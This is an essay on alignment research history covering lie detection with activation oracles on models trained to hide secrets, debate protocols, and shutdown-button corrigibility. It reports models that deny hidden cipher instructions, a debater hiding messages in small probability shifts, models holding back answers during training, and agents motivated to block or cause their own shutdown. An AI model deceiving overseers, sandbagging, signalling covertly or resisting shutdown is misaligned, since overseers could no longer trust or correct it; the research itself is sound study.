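The activation oracle is the closest thing yet to ARC's reporter. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four language models. An oracle is a copy of a model with further training. Researchers run the original model on a prompt, record its activations, and add them to the oracle's own at placeholder positions in a new prompt. They then ask the oracle a question in ordinary English, such as "Is this statement true?" The oracle learns from about a million examples, which include answering questions about a model's hidden instructions and predicting the words that came before or after the recorded activations.

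Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models with planted secrets, taken from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). One set of models gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads activations. On models that follow a coded instruction and conceal it, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the earlier method 52 per cent. Cywiński and colleagues had found that the most effective methods needed no access to activations. In these methods, researchers write the beginning of a confession, such as "The secret is", and let the model finish it. The oracle matched or beat that approach on two of the three kinds of secret.

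An oracle often guesses wrong and does not indicate when it is unsure. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which an oracle reconstructs the text the model was reading and answers from that text alone. ARC's human simulator does much the same. Planted secrets help with this problem because the secret word appears nowhere in the text.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) compared three ways of catching lies told by eight models with hidden goals. Each model answered a question and was then asked, "Did you respond truthfully?" The median AUROC was 0.94 for an activation oracle, 0.91 for a probe and 0.91 for the model's own answer to the follow-up question. But with a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest answers, the three methods caught only 43, 40 and 39 per cent of the lies. If one answer in a hundred were a lie, such a detector would catch about 40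 of the 100 lies in 10,000 answers and flag about 200 honest answers.

### How to know that a model is lying

A false answer is a lie only if the model believes it is false, so these tests need evidence of what the model believes as well as of what is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used five settings with models from the AI company Anthropic. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers when the user seemed to intend harm. The researchers kept only questions that it answered correctly when asked neutrally. In another, they trained a model to obey instructions written in a cipher and to deny that it had received any. Since the model obeyed the instructions, it almost certainly understood them.

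They did not allow any method to train on labelled examples from the five settings. Training the models on unrelated examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27 to 52 per cent, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 per cent. For detecting lies, asking the model whether its own statement was true gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, asking a model trained for honesty the same question, reached 0.88. Probes for truth did worse than these simple approaches.

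In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that many models built for such research cannot be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. In either case, a detector that doesn't flag the statement as a lie has made no mistake. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that describe their hidden behaviour in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. The written reasoning is better evidence that a model believes the opposite of its answer, but relying on it limits the test to things a model can put into words.

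Casademunt and Cywiński (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that already give false or misleading answers on censored subjects, so they didn't need to plant secrets. The facts on these subjects are available elsewhere. Asking a censored model to judge its own answers worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model to judge them. Probes trained on unrelated data were an alternative that took less compute.

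### Progress on the original problem, or on an easier one

The quirky models provide the strongest case for progress. A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to predict either the correct answer or what the model was about to say, because the two always agreed on those questions. ARC had worried about this kind of choice, but its game could only show that the bad outcome was possible. Mallen and colleagues measured the outcome and found that probes in the middle layers mostly learned the correct answer.

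The main objection is that researchers knew the answers in all these tests. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not use questions that human experts cannot answer, because they would have had no answers to score the probes against. A probe that simulates a well-informed human would therefore also get full marks. The cipher test partly addresses this, because a method cannot pass it by copying overseers who do not know the cipher. But someone who knows the cipher can read the instruction, so a probe that simulates such a person could still pass.

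Models learn from human writing, so their representations of what humans know may also be unusually clear. For example, representing which city is a country's capital helps a model predict a lot of text. Reading that fact from the activations is therefore weak evidence that researchers could also read knowledge that appears in no text.

These tests are good for ruling out methods, but they can't show that a method will work in the cases ARC cared about, where people can't check the answers. If a method sorts film reviews by the word "banana" when people can check its answers, they have no reason to trust it in those cases.

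The difference also affects how much of the work AI can take over. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. The agents had benchmarks to score every attempt, and they succeeded with all ten. Chen and colleagues contrast these problems with eliciting latent knowledge, which they class as hard to supervise.

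### What the lower standard gained and gave up

The experimenters worked on a weaker version of the problem. They sought true answers from particular models on questions that people can check, and they have partly succeeded. Progress resumed because they could plant knowledge in a model and then score attempts to extract it. Within a year of CCS appearing, other researchers had shown that its loss did not single out knowledge. Changing names was enough to expose a shortcut in the first anomaly tests. Researchers could not have learned the recovery rates from arguments about possible failures, or found that way that asking a model directly often works about as well as reading its activations.

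In return, the researchers gave up any guarantee for a model that knows things people cannot check. They also mostly did not test models under pressure to defeat the detector. Cooney and colleagues call training models directly against detectors an important next step.

This history is a reason to compare every new method with the simplest alternative, and to vary details of a test that shouldn't matter. It is also a reason not to rely on an average score, because a detector with a good average could be close to useless on a particular task.

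## Obfuscated arguments in AI debate, 2020 to 2025

When people cannot check an AI's answer, they can have a second AI argue against it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way. All three were at OpenAI at the time, and Christiano founded ARC three years later. In the proposal, two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner.

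In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of arguments for each place, but each debater has a reason to raise the strongest point against the other's case.

The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues used a mathematical model to show how much debate could achieve if that is true. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2⁸⁰, which is about a trillion trillion. The judge could never count them. But Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. Bob picks out a wrong count, Alice divides that half again, and after eighty rounds they disagree about a single number,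 which the judge can test. With this kind of debate, a judge with little time can settle any question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, even if the computer would need an enormous amount of time.

This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly. Bob has to know which half Alice has miscounted, and finding out may take him as long as counting the primes.

### A hundred plausible steps

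Beth Barnes and Christiano tested debate on people. *Writeup*, their report with colleagues, described the aim as for people to get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. The debaters argued about physics problems involving icebergs, trains and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and decided later what it had meant. Under the new rules, the opponent could question one of that debater's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* a trick they could not stop, which they called the obfuscated argument.

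Suppose Alice claims that a very long number N is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that proves N is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into a hundred ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor of N. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without partly factoring N, which neither of them can do. If he challenges a claim at random, he has a 99 per cent chance of picking a true one. Even if he picks the false one, Alice can divide that range into a hundred smaller ones, and he has to guess again.

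The judge cannot take Bob's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Alice's argument has a hundred steps and one of them is wrong, so a judge who checks ten at random has only a 10 per cent chance of finding the mistake and telling her argument from a sound one.

Barnes and Christiano thought debate could probably cope with this particular example. Bob might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring N, so that if nobody finds one, the proof is probably sound. But they also had a general recipe for such arguments, which they illustrated in formal logic. To defend a claim X, Alice chooses a statement B that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

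- If B, then X.
- If the assertion above is true, then X.

Together these imply X. If X is true, both are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and Bob can't tell which without knowing whether B is true. Alice can defend each assertion the same way, so after seven rounds she has 128 steps, and if X is false, only one of them is false.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, an argument like this could be built for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments looked similar. Two of them had about thirty steps each with less than half of the argument written out. The two sides' probabilities for any one step were never further apart than about 100 per cent and 96 per cent, and a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to favour the honest side.

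This was a small study, and Barnes said that they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. Irving and others had raised the theoretical problem years earlier. The study newly observed that people could exploit this problem in ordinary language, on ordinary questions. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument from a debate only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw by searching, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws.

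### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) restricts debate to arguments small enough to write out in full. Alice writes out her whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. Bob reads it and points to one mistake, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater's work is roughly proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T. These bounds hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. In the 2018 model, the honest debater might have needed exponentially more time.

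Alice's hundred ranges no longer help her, because she would have to write out a division for every possible factor, about 10³⁰⁰ of them if N has 600 digits. Bob's proof that N is not prime is short enough to write out in full.

People also disagree, so Alice may instead have to state a probability, such as a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a serious flaw in a certain medical study. If Bob objects, the judge asks enough people to check her figure. Small errors in many such figures could add up, so the theorem requires that if no figure is off by more than ε, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kε, for some number K. The judge needs a number of opinions proportional to K², so the method saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

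Brown-Cohen and colleagues left obfuscated arguments as an open problem. Their method gives the honest debater an efficient strategy only because someone writes out the whole argument, and they asked whether another method could handle arguments too long to write out. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) later worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. For a computation of a million simple logical operations, 23 bits are enough. But this result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not help with obfuscation.

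### Betting on where the mistake is

Prover-estimator debate gives Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the mistake, only to say how likely it is to be in each place. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out the rules:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward that is larger the more Bob's estimate agrees with her.
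2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts.
4. The judge compares what those probabilities imply about the whole claim with Bob's earlier estimate for it. If the two differ in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses by the same amount. Bob gains whatever she loses.
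5. Alice chooses one part, which becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2.
6. In the last round a person judges the claim directly, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from that judgement.

The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so a debater who lies undetected in an early round can still lose more later than the lie gained.

In the example with the hundred ranges, Bob gives a probability of 0 that N is prime. He says that exactly one of Alice's hundred claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each claim has a 99 per cent probability of being true. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She then picks a range, which we assume for simplicity that a person can check. If she says that 99 per cent is too low, she wins 1 cent for every dollar at stake when the range contains no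 factor, which happens 99 times in a hundred, and loses 99 cents otherwise. Her average gain is zero, as it is if she says that 99 per cent is too high.

Alice can benefit only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is. The theory therefore assumes that the two have similar abilities, as copies of the same model would. Irving acknowledged in a discussion of the protocol that if Alice were a much stronger model, Bob might not be able to defend himself.

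### The theorem and its assumption

The theorem uses a measure of how fragile an argument is. Suppose each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, and the errors may be related in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For a debate with d rounds of splitting, the theorem has two halves:

- **If Alice is honest**, can answer every claim that comes up, and has a ρ-stable way of splitting them, she can guarantee herself an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the final stake. This holds however powerful Bob is.
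- **If Alice is dishonest**, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does and who keeps her average reward down. It can be at most 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This half does not need stability.

Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Developers can also tell from her average reward whether training has worked, because they know what an honest Alice would earn.

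Suppose Alice honestly defends a true claim with a hundred steps, all of which have to hold. Bob, who is dishonest, can say that the claim is false because one step is wrong, but that he doesn't know which, so each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right. Alice knows that every step is right, but whichever one she picks, Bob's estimate is only 1 percentage point too low. These small errors are enough to hide an error of 100 percentage points about the whole claim, so ρ is 100.

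By contrast, if the claim needs only 51 of a hundred pieces of evidence to be right, and all of them are in fact sound, ρ is only 2. If each piece has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, one is wrong on average. Fifty or more, enough to defeat the claim, can then be wrong at most 2 per cent of the time, since otherwise the average would be above one.

The difference grows over several rounds. Suppose Alice splits each claim into three parts over five rounds, giving 243 possible final claims. Training then needs a number of debates roughly proportional to ρ⁵ before it gets a useful signal. If every part has to hold, ρ is 3 and ρ⁵ is 243, so debate is no better than checking the final claims at random. If all the parts are true but any two out of three would be enough, ρ is 1.5 and ρ⁵ is about 8.

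Alice also has to split claims into only a few parts at a time, because the theorem's limit on Bob's computation grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. For a hundred parts, 2^(3q) has 91 digits. She could still reach a hundred ranges by halving about seven times.

The theorem establishes that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him. The proof starts with a Bob who treats every possibility as equally likely, then corrects his estimates whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. He needs only a limited number of corrections, but whoever makes them must already know the right answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody could run this procedure.

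The theorem that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras first published in June 2025 was also wrong. They had defined stability by the probability of each part given the earlier parts, instead of the probability of each part on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the corrected July 2026 version, which is described here.

### What the assumption leaves out

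Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol to other researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes replied that she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She argued that one can always defeat dishonest arguments by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part is still accepting the honest arguments that look the same. She did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. Irving agreed with her overall assessment.

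I think Barnes is right about this. A mathematical proof is the clearest case of an argument in which every step has to hold, and the protocol gives an honest debater little help with one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could check mathematical claims with the proof checker Lean and keep debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. That would handle proofs, but not long chains of practical reasoning that nobody can formalise.

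It is unclear how many honest arguments are stable. Barnes conceded that the debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, though the corrected paper does not include the proof. A judge would also have to know that the evidence was independent.

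In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They use a single model that proves its answer to the judge, but one of their two main methods needs a similar kind of stability, meaning that a small fraction of wrong human judgements cannot change the answer. If an answer survives ten wrong judgements in a hundred, a cheating model has to get more than ten wrong, and thirty random checks would miss all of them less than 5 per cent of the time. If a single error can change the answer, the judge may have to check everything. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method with a single prover can avoid this for every computation. Whether debate also needs stability is still an open question, but the proof makes the assumption look less like a peculiarity of one protocol.

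Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, to play prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The models did not learn to play well. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the provers' average rewards stayed near or below zero. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through training. But their provers often split claims into parts that had little to do with the original claims, which could explain the failure without any fault in the protocol. Guan and Hou say the results do not refute the protocol, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

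A debater can also be correct and still misuse the debate. The 2023 method requires Alice's probabilities to be accurate only to within a margin, so she can push them slightly up or down to send a message. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the information she can send this way grows with the number of rounds, even though each change is too small to affect the result. They propose checking several rounds together for persistent bias, which limits this kind of message but not every kind.

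Alice can also exploit the judge's systematic errors. If people consistently find unpleasant claims less believable, for example, she can steer the debate towards such claims. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists this as an open problem, along with the possibility that a model will hold back its best answers during training so that training cannot reinforce them.

### How the problem came to move

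Researchers reduced the problem of obfuscated arguments but did not solve it. A dishonest debater can no longer win just by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it, but an honest debater may lose if the truth depends on too many steps all being correct.

The experiments started this progress. Irving and others had known about the difficulty in theory, but it became the main obstacle only after Barnes and Christiano had dealt with the other tricks. Because it had appeared in real debates, researchers had evidence that it mattered, which ARC's builder-breaker method could not provide for its counterexamples. Complexity theory then gave the problem a precise form, in which an honest debater might need exponentially more computation than a dishonest one. Researchers could then look for rules that avoided this, and they found some by requiring less of Bob and adding an assumption about Alice's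 arguments. Barnes and Christiano had already suggested in 2020 that robust arguments might be safe to trust, and the later work added a game that could use this idea.

The case supports testing a proposal on people before AI systems are good enough to use it, and asking whether a player really has to do everything the rules demand. It also warns against relying on a new theorem before others have checked its definitions, since this one was wrong for about a year. And it suggests continuing experiments after the theory starts to work. Irving said in 2025 that most of the later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so there is still little evidence about how often the assumption holds.

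## Which working habits can be tested against these histories

Several people who worked on these problems have also published advice on how to do such work. We can check that advice against what happened only if we turn it into claims that a history could contradict. "Think hard about the problem" is untestable because it fits every outcome, but "set a test that you currently fail" can be checked, since the histories might show that doing so made no difference.

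### What the researchers recommend

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes the alternation between proposals and failure stories that ARC later turned into the game of builder and breaker. The post says more about what to do when the search gets stuck:

- If he can't think of a failure, he makes the algorithm more precise, which usually makes a failure easier to find. If a precise algorithm survives, someone should build it and see how it works.
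- If every algorithm fails, he tries to design a new one around the known failures.
- If he has no new ideas, he adds detail to the failure stories to see whether they contradict themselves or known facts. He may also add an assumption about the world that rules some of them out.
- If the stories hold up, he tries to combine them into an argument that the task is impossible. He counts this as a second kind of victory.

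One of his stories did turn out to be impossible when worked out in more detail. It involved an AI that predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, but the simulation would have to include the computer that runs it, which can't be done. Ruling out this story didn't remove the problem, because an AI with a coarser model that people still couldn't understand would cause the same trouble.

In the comments, Rohin Shah asked how Christiano knows when a failure story is good enough to justify looking for another algorithm. Shah's example was iterated amplification, which trains AI assistants to help people judge the work of more capable AIs. People had objected early on that this might not work for translating between two languages if each person knew only one of them. Christiano answered that a story counts until someone shows it to be implausible. But he also remembered discussing the translation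 example at a workshop in about 2016, and until mid-2017 he still thought that something like amplification might work without too many big changes. If he was right to persist, as he may have been, the advice leaves out something as important as the rule, which is how to judge when to ignore it.

Mark Xu's advice, which grew out of long conversations with Christiano, is more about daily routine. Xu recommends working on cases small enough to solve by hand, specifying every detail, and turning what you did into a general method. Xu would start to worry after spending more than about three days on one step, such as looking for counterexamples, without moving to another. Xu warns that a complicated method may succeed on all the small cases only because a much simpler one would have succeeded too.

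MIRI gave different advice in its strategy update of November 2018. It described much of its work as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. On this view, people should be able to say what a solution to a problem would look like before they try to solve it.

| Advice | What should happen if it is good | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
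| Set a test that you currently fail | People with a test drop bad ideas sooner and get results more often | People with a clear test stay stuck just as long |
| Look for failures on paper first | Each failure suggests the next method | Failures pile up without suggesting anything |
| Change the question after repeated identical failures | Progress on the new question helps with the old one | Only the new question moves |
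| Become less confused before trying to solve the problem | Once the definition is right, the rest is fairly easy | People agree on a definition and stay stuck |
| Work on small cases | What works there also works on larger cases | Small cases succeed for reasons that larger ones lack |

The advice about confusion is the hardest to test, because people can say that almost any result, even a failed attempt, made them less confused. It becomes testable if researchers write down beforehand which question they cannot yet state precisely, and check a few years later whether they can.

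### Why a few successes prove little

People mostly write histories of problems that moved, and recent mathematics shows how much that can leave out. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000, so roughly nine in ten are missing from the results. OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Without that data, nobody can tell what the solved problems had in common that the others lacked. Likewise, if we study only the researchers who succeeded, we can't tell which of their working habits the others lacked.

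One precaution is to choose the problems before anyone knows the outcome. *Q* (2026), an assessment of whether AI has accelerated discovery, does this by counting solutions to problems on existing lists, including David Hilbert's, Stephen Smale's and Ben Green's. In August it counted three problems solved with AI that year, one only in part. Alignment theory has one such list, the agenda that MIRI published in December 2014. It included trust in successors and logical uncertainty, which progressed, and two problems that progressed much less and so provide a useful comparison.

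Hindsight can mislead even when everyone is honest. Xu quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's account, in more than twenty steps, of how people typically solve a major problem. In one step, somebody borrows a method from another field, as with the fixed-point theorems. In another, researchers combine methods that each handle some of the cases, as with logical induction. In a third, counterexamples force them to give up a promising approach, as with ELK. The account is probably accurate, but because it has a step to fit every history, it cannot explain why one problem progressed and another did not.

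Chance also produces patterns when the number of cases is small. Suppose a habit makes no difference and half of all researchers have it. The probability that four successful groups all have it is 1 in 16. But if we look for a dozen independent habits of this kind, the probability that at least one appears in all four groups is 54 per cent.

These histories cover fewer than four independent groups. Christiano took part in the early work on successors, the probabilistic truth result, reflective oracles, programs that cooperate by proof, debate and ELK, so the cases reflect, to a considerable extent, the habits of one small circle of people.

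Nobody can know how research in 2015 would have gone without the Benford test. The closest comparison is that someone using a different framework passed a version of the test within a week of Garrabrant's post. That suggests that more than one approach could pass the test, and that passing it is therefore weak evidence about any one researcher's way of working.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

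The first comparison problem, which logical induction left open, is how an agent should reason about a choice that its own program rules out. Researchers call the supposition that the agent makes such a choice a logical counterfactual. In the simplest example, the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10. It knows its own program and the rules of the game, searches for proofs about what each choice would pay, and acts on the first set of proofs it finds that covers both choices.

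Let X be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent proves X first, it takes the $5. The first half of X is then true, and so is the second half, because the agent did not take the $10 and anything follows from a false supposition. So if X is provable, X is true. The agent's theory can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. If the agent finds this proof first, it takes the $5.

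One repair adds a rule that the agent takes any action it proves it will not take. The theory also proves that taking the $10 pays $10, so if it proved X, it would prove that the agent won't take the $10. The agent would then take it, which would make the theory inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove X.

Sam Eisenstat's troll bridge problem, which Abram Demski wrote up in 2019, shows that this is not enough. An agent gains something by crossing a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's theory is inconsistent. If the theory proved that crossing ends badly, the agent would cross only if the theory also proved something incompatible with that, or proved that the agent wouldn't cross. In either case, the theory would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the theory proves that crossing ends badly, crossing does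 end badly, and by Löb's theorem the theory proves that crossing ends badly. The agent therefore doesn't cross, although its theory is consistent and the bridge is safe.

Work on this problem has followed all the recommended habits. The problem can be stated in one sentence, everyone agrees on the right answer, people can see when a proposal fails, and researchers found a new counterexample after each repair. They can block a particular bad proof, but they still lack a general account of which suppositions about its own choices an agent should believe.

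### An agent that accepts correction

The second comparison problem is corrigibility. People want an AI that lets them shut it down or correct it, without trying to cause this itself. In the usual toy version, the agent has an ordinary goal and a shutdown button. If it expects to score more while running, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the button, and if it expects to score more when shut down, it has a reason to press the button itself.

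Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting the agent's score when someone presses the shutdown button, so that it expects the same score either way. A 2015 MIRI paper showed that this can give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. With the adjustment, the agent in effect maximises the score it expects if nobody presses the button. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether it scores 100 or 0. If the agent does nothing, that expected score is 50. If it arranges for someone to press the button whenever the toss would give it 0, the button goes unpressed only when it scores 100, so the expected score rises to 100.

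A 2023 contest on this problem and one other drew 118 entries. Maximilian Snyder won a prize for proving that two natural requirements are incompatible. The first is that, of two actions with the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher average score. The second is that it prefers any action that scores better both if shutdown happens and if it doesn't, so that it never gives up any score just to change the chance of shutdown. Four actions are enough to show the conflict:

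| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 8 | 7.2 |
| C | 10% | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| D | 90% | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |

A is better than B in both columns of scores, so the agent prefers A to B. B and C have the same chance of shutdown and B has the higher average, so the agent prefers B to C. By the same reasoning, it prefers C to D and D to A, so its preferences are circular.

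Elliott Thornley won the largest prize by looking for an assumption to give up, and chose the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. For example, someone may have no preference between two careers, and still have none after one of the salaries rises by $100. An agent that lacks a preference in this way between being shut down sooner and later has no reason to give anything up to hasten or delay shutdown. Thornley described the proposed training method as speculative and thought it might not stop agents from causing shutdown in cases like the coin toss.

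The corrigibility researchers had a toy model, counterexamples, impossibility results, a contest and a weakened assumption, which is nearly everything people credit for progress on other problems. They have learned a lot about which requirements conflict, but they have not agreed on a solution. *ai for agent foundations etc*, a forum post from March 2026, lists Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* among recent work.

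These two cases are evidence that the habits are not enough on their own. The habits may still help, since these problems may be harder and researchers without the habits might have achieved even less. But it is hard to argue that MIRI's progress on logical uncertainty came from stating problems precisely, because the same people stated these problems just as precisely at the same time.

### Experiments on people who are stuck

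Psychologists can give many people the same problem and vary one thing, which is impossible with the histories. The best-studied advice is to set a problem aside for a while. In 2009 Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined 117 studies in which some people took a break from a problem and others worked on it continuously. Those who took a break did better by about 0.29 standard deviations, so if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who took the break would have done better about 58 per cent of the time.

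The benefit of a break was larger for tasks such as thinking of many uses for an object than for puzzles with a single answer. It was also larger when people had worked on the problem for longer before stopping, and smaller when they spent the break on something demanding. That fits the common advice to work hard first and then go for a walk. But most of these studies used puzzles that take minutes, with breaks of a similar length. A problem that several people have failed to solve for years is a different kind of problem, and the studies provide no estimate of how much a break would help with one.

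Studies of working scientists are closer to these histories but have weaker designs. Shelly Gable, Elizabeth Hopper and Jonathan Schooler asked physicists and writers to record their best idea each day for about two weeks. Roughly a fifth of the ideas came while the participants were doing something other than work and thinking about something else. The participants rated these ideas as no more creative than the rest, but more often said the ideas had got them past an obstacle. Garrabrant's walk to work is a similar case, though about four fifths of the ideas in the study came in other ways. Milos Savic recorded nine mathematicians proving theorems alone with no time limit. Several got stuck and then recovered, sometimes after turning to something else, but Savic had no comparison group and so could not measure how much turning to something else had helped.

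The best-known evidence on groups comes from the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who followed several molecular biology laboratories in the 1990s and recorded their meetings. Two of the laboratories had the same problem with proteins sticking to a filter. One, made up of specialists in the same bacterium, spent weeks trying different methods. The other, whose members had varied training, found a solution within minutes of discussing the problem at a meeting. This fits the work on logic, which used tools from economics and statistics. But Dunbar was comparing two groups on one problem, so his evidence has much the same weakness as the histories.

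### When a machine can search for the proof

AI gives researchers a new way to make progress on stuck problems, at least in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. One was the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with internal Claude models. These systems do more than find exceptions to general claims. Counterexamples settled only 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, according to Leech and colleagues, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use.

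There is no clear example yet of AI settling a conjecture that alignment theorists had stated in advance. This is weaker evidence about AI than it sounds, because the field has few such conjectures. djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, but such a ranking cannot include problems that nobody has managed to state.

ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture, about circuits that behave in a remarkable way, is precise enough for a machine to try to prove or disprove. Disproving it would be a huge result because it would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some puzzles have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. If P = NP, a fast program could determine directly whether a circuit is remarkable, and the conjecture would be true. Proving the conjecture may be easier, and would at least show that the advice ARC hopes to find exists for these circuits.

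ARC's staff already use AI for mathematics. Mike Winer, who joined in 2024, began by trying to prove a conjecture of his own and now has models work on several problems at once, according to newmoney's *AI*, which retells a New York Times article. The statistician Reese Pathak, who visited ARC, said that AI systems solve in hours problems he had expected to work on for years, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which is based on the same article.

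AI agents have already made large gains in some alignment-related work where the target was set beforehand. Resolution, an AI safety company, wanted a computer-checked version of a known theorem, the resolution of singularities, which it uses to study how neural networks generalise. A researcher and AI agents wrote a 112-page plan based on the existing literature, and the agents carried it out. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 478*, this took about a week and an estimated $135,000 of computing, and produced some 600,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The agents that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour at Anthropic had a score to improve. They found a method against deception that beat the ideas of experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

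### When the missing thing is a definition

Winer's June 2026 account for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) shows that help from AI systems is likely to be uneven. Designing estimators for new kinds of network is easy to divide up. ARC could ask one academic to extend its methods to transformers, the kind of network behind language models, and another to study a different sort of computation. AI systems could presumably take on the same tasks. Within a few months, ARC had also gone from not knowing how to approach real-world data to having a series of bounded technical problems to work on. But ARC has no agreed way to describe the structure inside a trained network, and has spent little time on what an AI should be aligned to. ARC calls even the matching sampling principle a "semi-formalization" of the belief behind its research.

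A proof checker does not test whether a formal statement matches the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, 42 per cent of OpenAI's results had complete proofs in Lean, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements were the right ones. Mathematicians can do that by comparing each formal statement with the original. For a word like "explanation" or "mechanistic", there is no original statement to compare with, so researchers have to judge whether a proposed definition serves its purpose.

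AI may still help researchers choose between definitions. Christiano compares alignment with early cryptography, where researchers first told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only later arrived at exact definitions of security. People judge such a definition largely by its consequences, so if an AI can work these out for a hundred candidates in an afternoon, researchers can discard most of them much sooner. This would also have helped with debate, where a wrong theorem stood for about a year because of its definition of stability.

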